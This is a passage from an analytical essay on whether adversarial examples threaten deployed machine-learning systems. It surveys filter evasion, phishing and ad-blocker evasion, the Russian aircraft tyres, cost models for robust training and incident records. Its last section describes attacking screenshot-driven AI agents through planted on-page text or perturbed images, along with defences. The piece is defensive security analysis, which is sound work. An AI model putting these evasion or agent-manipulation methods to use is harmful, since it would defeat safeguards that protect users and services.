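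Computed perturbations can also defeat commercial filters. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, explicit source images got past the safeguards of commercial image generators after being perturbed to have features similar to those of harmless pictures. Unlike colour inversion, such a perturbation can leave the picture looking normal, which matters if the attacker needs a usable image or expects a person to glance at it.

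*MIRAGE* (2026) attacks image filters to protect people from unwanted manipulation of their photographs. It adds a perturbation to an ordinary photograph so that moderation software mistakes it for banned content. An AI editing service with such a filter should then refuse to alter the photograph. Earlier methods of this type needed the gradient of the editing model. *MIRAGE* targets the filter instead, so one perturbed photograph might be protected against many services. However, a service would remove this protection if it made its moderation more robust.

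### Ad blockers and phishing detectors

Ad blockers traditionally search a web page's code for signs of ads, and publishers respond by disguising the code. A blocker that analyzes the page as the user sees it should avoid this problem, since an ad has to be visible to work. *AdVersarial* (2018) tested seven such detectors and fooled all of them in every test by changing ads, the logos that mark them as ads, or the page's ordinary content.

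The advertiser has most of the advantages here. Anyone can install a blocker and test changes on their own computer, and a publisher who finds a change that works can use it on every visitor. Users can see that an ad has got through but can't do much about it. The paper also describes an attack in which one user uploads an altered picture to Facebook and the blocker removes another user's post as if it were an ad. A blocker that looked at each post separately would be less exposed to this.

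Phishing detectors try to recognise web pages that imitate a bank or an email provider to steal passwords. The one in Google's Chrome browser reports millions of attacks a week, according to *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). After researchers showed how to evade an earlier version, Google added a neural network that classifies pages by their appearance. The same paper tests whether this network can be evaded.

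Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, say that evidence of phishing pages evading detectors comes from analyses of real pages as well as academic studies. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues collected screenshots of 100 evasive phishing pages. A fraudster who writes the whole page has simpler options than computing gradients, such as leaving out the logo if a detector uses it to identify the imitated brand.

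Such changes can go only so far before the page stops fooling the victim. A page without a logo may get past the software but fail to convince anyone to type in a password. A subtle computed perturbation would avoid this trade-off. Fraudsters have little reason to make the extra effort now, but they might if detectors got better at handling crude changes.

### Tyres on Russian aircraft

In late August 2023, satellite images showed Russian Tu-95 bombers with car tyres laid over their wings and fuselages at the Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. Later images showed tyres on other aircraft, including an Su-34 strike jet. The Telegram channel that posted the Su-34 photograph didn't say what the tyres were for, according to The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*. Russia hasn't explained them either, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some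 Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*.

Outside observers had two main theories. Business Insider reports that some thought the tyres were a crude shield against drones. The War Zone, a military news site, argued that they were meant to confuse missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures. Tyres could break up an aircraft's heat pattern and spoil the match. Ukraine had begun to use missiles with infrared seekers at about that time, which fits this theory but doesn't prove it. The War Zone said in an early report, *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, that nobody knew how well the tyres worked.

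At a public discussion of AI in Washington in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the example of someone searching for a plane in a picture taken from above. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported her remarks. Its article, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, says that she confirmed its theory.

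Her quoted words support a weaker claim. In them she describes an effect on computer vision models, but not why Russia used the tyres or whether any missile missed because of them. Satellites and high-flying drones also take pictures from above, so her example fits a search for aircraft at least as well as a missile's final approach. The difference matters because an analyst can recheck a satellite image in which the software found nothing, but there may be no one to correct a missile in flight.

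If Moore is right about the models, the tyres can work as an adversarial example in the broad sense, one that requires no computation. A likely explanation is that the models had learned from pictures of aircraft without tyres. Moore proposed that soldiers in the field label new images and retrain the model themselves. If retraining takes six months, she pointed out, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day.

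## Why few deployed uses meet the conditions for an attack

If a missile misses a bomber because of the tyres on its wings, the bomber's owner has gained a great deal. In most of the other cases, it is hard to name anyone who would both profit from the error and choose this way of causing it. The reasons come down to five conditions. An adversarial example is a practical threat if:

1. the model's output leads to an action with real consequences;
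2. someone gains from the error;
3. that person can shape what the model receives;
4. they have no easier way to get the same result;
5. nothing later in the process catches the error in time.

Many sign readers fail the first condition because their output only changes a display. The camera on an industrial press fails the second because nobody profits when it misses a worker's hand. On a car, a perturbation of 8/255 fails the third because someone would have to edit the image between the camera and the model. Attacks are likely where these conditions hold, but they are possible elsewhere. A vandal may only want to watch a car stop, and someone may choose a harder method because it leaves less evidence.

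The table applies the conditions to computed adversarial examples, which require an optimiser and a model to run it on. The entries are judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Use | Real consequences | Someone gains | Can shape the input | No easier method | Nothing catches the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs, with a driver | Sometimes | Unclear | Yes | No, remove the sign | No, the driver can |
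| Industrial press | Yes | No | Rarely | – | Depends on the machine |
| Security camera | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | True if nobody is watching |
| Face recognition at a gate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, wear a disguise | True if there is no guard |
| Baggage X-ray | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No, a screener sees the image |
| Images in insurance claims | If software decides | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Sometimes true |
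| Image filters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, invert the colours | Often true |
| Phishing detectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, leave out the logo | True unless the victim notices |
| Missile or drone targeting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, use tyres or netting | Possibly true |

No use clearly passes the fourth test for computed perturbations. But in the broad sense, inverted colours and a missing logo are also adversarial examples, since someone chose them to make a model err. They pass the fourth test automatically because they are the easy method. If they are counted, image filters and phishing detectors meet nearly all the conditions, and people attack them every day. The claim that few uses are at risk is therefore much better supported for computed perturbations than for adversarial examples in general.

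### What an attacker has to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues made an early, detailed version of this argument in 2018, sorting attackers by what each is free to submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with a change that nobody can see | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A harasser posts intimate pictures of a particular person |
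| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Someone on a banned list walks past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers the attacker's content | A spammer sends an advertisement as a picture |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises faces |

Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed something close to the first row, in which the attacker is given a random image and may change it only within a small budget. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would face that limit, and found none. Attackers might prefer a change that nobody notices, but they would use a visible one if nothing else worked.

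To show how much the choice of constraint matters, they tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the strongest defence of the time for handwritten digits. Changing only the background pixels, which left every digit readable, reduced its accuracy to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across the image. This attack needed no access to the network and took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

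An attacker who can choose the starting image may not need to alter it. If a filter misses 5% of banned pictures, someone with 50 different ones can expect two or three to get through. A robust version of the filter would help this attacker if it missed 13% of unaltered banned pictures, because they could then expect six or seven to get through.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with his co-authors about how to weigh such errors. He argued that, for security, the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared with other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error in one step on most undefended networks. His argument is strongest when the attacker needs the model to fail on one particular input every time, as a harasser with one picture does. A spammer who can write a new advertisement has less need for a repeatable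 error.

### The stop sign on the ground

Gilmer and colleagues compared the attacks usually used to motivate this research with the attacker's other options. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in storms, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing one. A driver who alters a licence plate to confuse a traffic camera may only cause a person to look at the photograph. A forger who alters a cheque to fool a cash machine's reader still has to get it past a bank teller.

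Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Suppose a road crew replaces a fallen sign within a day, but leaves one with graffiti-like stickers for a month. If 1,000 automated cars pass each day and the stickers fool one in 20, they cause 1,500 misses over the month, compared with 1,000 for the fallen sign. Human drivers would also notice and report a fallen sign, while the stickers would affect only automated cars. That could suit someone who wanted to discredit a particular company. A car with a map of stop signs could resist both attacks.

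Cars in one fleet run the same software, so a pattern that works on one probably works on all of them. This makes the pattern more worth designing, but a sticker at one junction still reaches only the cars that pass it. The company could also fix every car with one update if it found out about the attack. Scale helps an attacker more with digital images, because a single picture on a popular website can reach a great many models with no extra effort.

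Robustness may also matter where there is no attacker. In a safety-critical use, an optimiser can find failures that ordinary testing would miss, though these may be failures that would almost never happen by accident. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data in which an adversary reliably found errors near ordinary inputs, although the model got fewer than one in 100 million of those inputs wrong. For a car, a search over glare, fog and fallen signs would be a more useful test than one over tiny pixel changes. Robustness to natural conditions can still overlap with robustness to attacks. Robustdepth, the depth estimator that best resisted the whole-car pattern, was trained on simulated bad weather and not on attacks.

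In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues describe trying to break deployed systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. Their findings support Gilmer and colleagues. Simple attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses were in the code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

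Evtimov and colleagues also found some protection at the system level. Even with complete knowledge of the software and the models, an attacker seldom succeeded at the first attempt, which gives the operator a chance to block anyone who submits several bad inputs. On video, physical adversarial objects worked in some frames and failed in others, and they suggest treating that inconsistency as a warning sign.

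### When a robust model pays for itself

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company has to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) analyze this decision with a simple cost model in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*.

Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. The two models cost the same per input when

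cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The left side is the ordinary model, which every attack fools. The right side is the robust model, which gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. Subtracting the ordinary errors that both models make leaves

cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)z + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Moving the terms with z to one side gives cₐpA = z[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]. If r = cₐ / cₙ is the cost of an adversarial error relative to an ordinary one, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

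z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

The corresponding equation in the paper is missing a z in one term. With equal costs, the printed version reduces to pA = 1, which holds only if every input is an attack and the model is perfect. The version that Raff and colleagues published in 2025 has the same misprint. Their result for equal costs, z = pA, is correct.

If ordinary accuracy is 95%, 1% of inputs are adversarial and costs are equal, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The table gives this limit in percentage points for other values, with ordinary accuracy fixed at 95%.

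| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times more | Attack costs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

The figure of almost 48 points is correct, though it sounds absurd. If an ordinary error costs 1 unit and a successful attack costs 100, the ordinary model's errors cost about 105 units over 100 inputs that include one attack. A model that is right only 47% of the time, attacked or not, also costs about 105. Few companies would tolerate such a model, but the example shows how heavily the answer depends on r. Raff and colleagues point out that r can be very large in lending, because an honest borrower may return money paid by mistake, while a fraudster will move it abroad.

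The model's most doubtful assumption is that attacks have no effect on a robust model. Let k be the share of attacks that the robust model withstands, among inputs that it would otherwise get right. The limit becomes

z = rpkA / (1 − p + rpk)

The leading ImageNet model on RobustBench has a k of about 0.79, because its accuracy falls from 78.8% to 62.12% under attack. With this k and 1% attacks, the limit on acceptable accuracy loss drops from 0.95 to 0.75 points for equal costs and from 48 to 42 for r = 100. These corrections are small, but they apply only to attackers who stay within the perturbation budget. The robust model may withstand far fewer attacks that use a patch or invert the colours. The limit is zero if k is zero, and with k at 0.1 and r at 100 it is 8.7 points, about what robust ImageNet models lose on average compared with ordinary ones of the same design.

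The assumption about the ordinary model is too pessimistic. Raff and colleagues themselves cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% with full knowledge. If only a third of attacks fool the ordinary model, the limit for equal costs falls from 0.95 to about 0.28 points. The share p can also change, because attackers will use a method more often if it works and may give up if it stops working. A company that estimates p from a quiet year could therefore underinvest.

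Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation with measured accuracies instead of assumed ones. To justify choosing one adversarially trained network over an undefended one, a developer would have to expect attacks at least 7.1% of the time, all within the perturbation budget used in training. That rate seems implausible for a car's camera. An image filter on a site where many users are determined to break the rules might face that many attacks, though not of the type the network was trained to resist.

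Training costs make a robust model even harder to justify. If all errors cost the same amount c, the robust model saves c(pA − z) per input. If an error costs $10, 1% of inputs are attacks and the robust model gives up half a percentage point of accuracy, it saves 4.5 cents per input. An extra $100,000 of training would then pay for itself after 2.2 million inputs. Raff and colleagues say robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That looks too high for the standard method, which takes about eleven times as much with a ten-step attack.

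They advise most companies to spend the money elsewhere, for example on checking a random sample of predictions by hand or requiring users to identify themselves. They make exceptions for governments, banks, and for firms whose models go into other companies' products. They expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest route left, as companies close off the others.

### What companies and attackers report

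In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues investigated whether attackers outside research use gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples. They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of those pages were unlike anything in its training data, and the few they examined more closely used tricks that were decades old.

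Their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. When they presented the work, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A crude attack can be the rational choice. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but an attacker who pays people by the hour might prefer the third-placed team's method. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

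Surveys of practitioners also suggest that attacks with adversarial examples are rare. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether they had seen anyone get around their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. When asked for details, most described data breaches or other ordinary security problems, or gave too little information to classify. Only three described evasion, the survey's term for an attack with adversarial examples. One case involved job applicants. The other two involved image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

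The respondents who considered evasion irrelevant to their work gave reasons that match the conditions above. Eleven said an attacker couldn't reach the input, ten said the attack didn't apply to their use, and seven doubted that anyone would want to try. Some others thought such attacks were easy to carry out and hard to defend against.

A larger survey measured the third condition more directly. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders enough access for a white-box attack, but 34.6% gave enough for attacks that don't require access to the model itself. A substantial share of the systems were therefore open to some kind of attack.

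Black-box attacks also depend on how many queries a system allows. Most of those that Grosse and colleagues compared with practice needed at least 100 queries, and many needed up to 1,000. In the survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries and about 16% allowed fewer than 100. Roughly 24% allowed more than 1,000 or set no limit. These figures may understate the exposure of cameras in public places, where anyone can put an object in view without submitting a query.

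Even an attacker with unlimited queries may fail. Wu et al. (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, tested black-box attacks on commercial cloud services instead of laboratory copies of models. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well on the real services. Wu et al. blame the difference on several common mistakes in the earlier tests.

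### Incident records up to 2026

The search by Apruzzese and colleagues is now four years old, and a new search might find something that it didn't. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites the 2022 work for this and adds no new evidence.

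MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2026). It labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and Cunningham (2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort techniques by these labels. This helps users tell real attacks from staged ones, since the catalogue includes both. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of one catalogue record, reports that MITRE's own testers fooled a commercial face identification service, and classifies this as an exercise.

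Another record, PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, describes a real incident in which adversarial examples from unknown attackers turned up in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The case closely resembles the one that Apruzzese and colleagues investigated, so it may not be independent evidence. Calling the examples adversarial also doesn't mean that anyone computed a gradient to make them.

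Raff and colleagues reviewed the ATLAS cases and other well-known attacks, and discussed eight. In one, criminals in China obtained $77 million by defeating the face recognition that a government tax system used to approve invoices. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes that imitated a live person's responses. This case meets every condition for an attack in the broad sense, and it shows that face recognition can be security-critical in practice. The deepfakes took some technical skill, but they worked by resembling the right person, not by adding a pattern that only a machine would misread. Raff and colleagues say a fingerprint check or cryptographic key would have prevented much of the fraud.

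Many attacks on AI target something other than the model. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025), a presentation on real attacks, includes examples aimed at the computers that host AI systems.

### How much the missing reports tell us

Attacks may also go unrecorded. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. Those who do notice an attack may not know how to report it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) notes that organisations have had no guidance on describing AI security incidents, and proposes a standard format.

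If each attack has an independent chance q of reaching a public record, N attacks leave no record with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. With q at 50%, five attacks would leave no record only 3% of the time. With q at 1%, 100 attacks would leave none 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 attacks to bring that down to 5%. An empty record is therefore strong evidence against frequent attacks only where someone would probably notice one.

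The chance that an attack would be discovered varies greatly between uses. Police and insurers investigate serious crashes, and a patterned sign would probably still be there when they arrived, although they would have to suspect that it played a part. An infrared beam would leave no trace. An insurer that receives a slightly altered photograph of a borderline mole might never have a reason to examine it again. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence that people aren't causing crashes with printed patterns, but poor evidence that they aren't using altered images for fraud.

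Companies notice crudely altered images and disguised phishing pages in large numbers, so if computed perturbations were common against the same systems, some would probably have turned up too. But a good perturbation is harder to spot than inverted colours, and a company mainly sees the attacks that its detector flags or scores as uncertain. I think the evidence suggests that computed attacks are rare where crude ones work, though it can't show that they never happen.

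### Driverless cars, drones and agents

Mahmood, Ertan and van Dijk argue in *Beyond stop signs* (2026) that evasion matters more than the famous demonstrations suggest, and that those demonstrations have made the problem easy to dismiss as a curiosity. They have a point, because the conditions for an attack describe how people use a model, and that use can change while the model's weakness stays the same. Three newer uses give software more freedom to act on visual input.

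The first is the driverless car. In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) compare attacks across the standard levels of vehicle automation. Up to level 3, a person can take over when something goes wrong. At levels 4 and 5 there may be no driver, and perhaps no pedals or steering wheel. Marchiori and colleagues expect that as automation increases, attacks that only disrupt the car will become easier, while forcing a particular error will stay difficult. They infer this from vehicle design and don't test it, but it agrees with the results for the simulated driving agents, which stopped for a patch far more readily than they left their lane.

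A driverless car therefore meets the first condition more fully and lacks the human check that the fifth depends on. Other checks, such as the lidar and radar on Waymo's robotaxis, may replace it. The second and fourth conditions have changed less. A thief or a protester might gain by stopping a robotaxi, but could do that by stepping in front of it. Adversarial patterns make more sense for someone who wants to stop many cars without being there, or to lead one to a different place, as the attack with a moving screen did in simulation.

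Drones that pick out targets with their own cameras meet the conditions most clearly. The model's output can decide whether a weapon strikes, and the target's owner has a strong motive to prevent a strike and time to paint or cover the target. If the drone has lost contact with its operator, nobody can correct its mistakes. The attacker also has better access to the model than in most civilian cases, since an army that captures a working drone may be able to extract it. Governments have the resources to exploit this access, which is one reason Raff and colleagues single out governments.

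It is less clear whether computed patterns would be worth the trouble. Nets, smoke and decoys also work against human observers and don't depend on one version of the software, whereas a computed pattern might stop working after the next update. All of these methods produce adversarial examples in the broad sense if someone uses them to fool the drone's model, so this use is security-critical whichever method works better.

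The third use is the AI agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. It might buy something, send a file or change a setting. Anyone who can place a picture on a web page the agent visits controls part of what it sees, and avoids the problems of printing, distance and lighting that weaken physical attacks. The attack still has to work after the picture is resized and compressed. Commercial models that answer questions about images make mistakes on perturbed photographs, and many agents rely on the same kind of model.

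Here too, an attacker can more easily write instructions in plain text on the page and hope that the agent follows them. Developers can look for such text, limit what the agent may do, or ask the user to confirm a payment. All three make this attack harder, but only the last two also help against a computed image that looks like an ordinary product photograph. If developers get good at filtering text but leave agents free to act alone, such an image could become the easiest method left.
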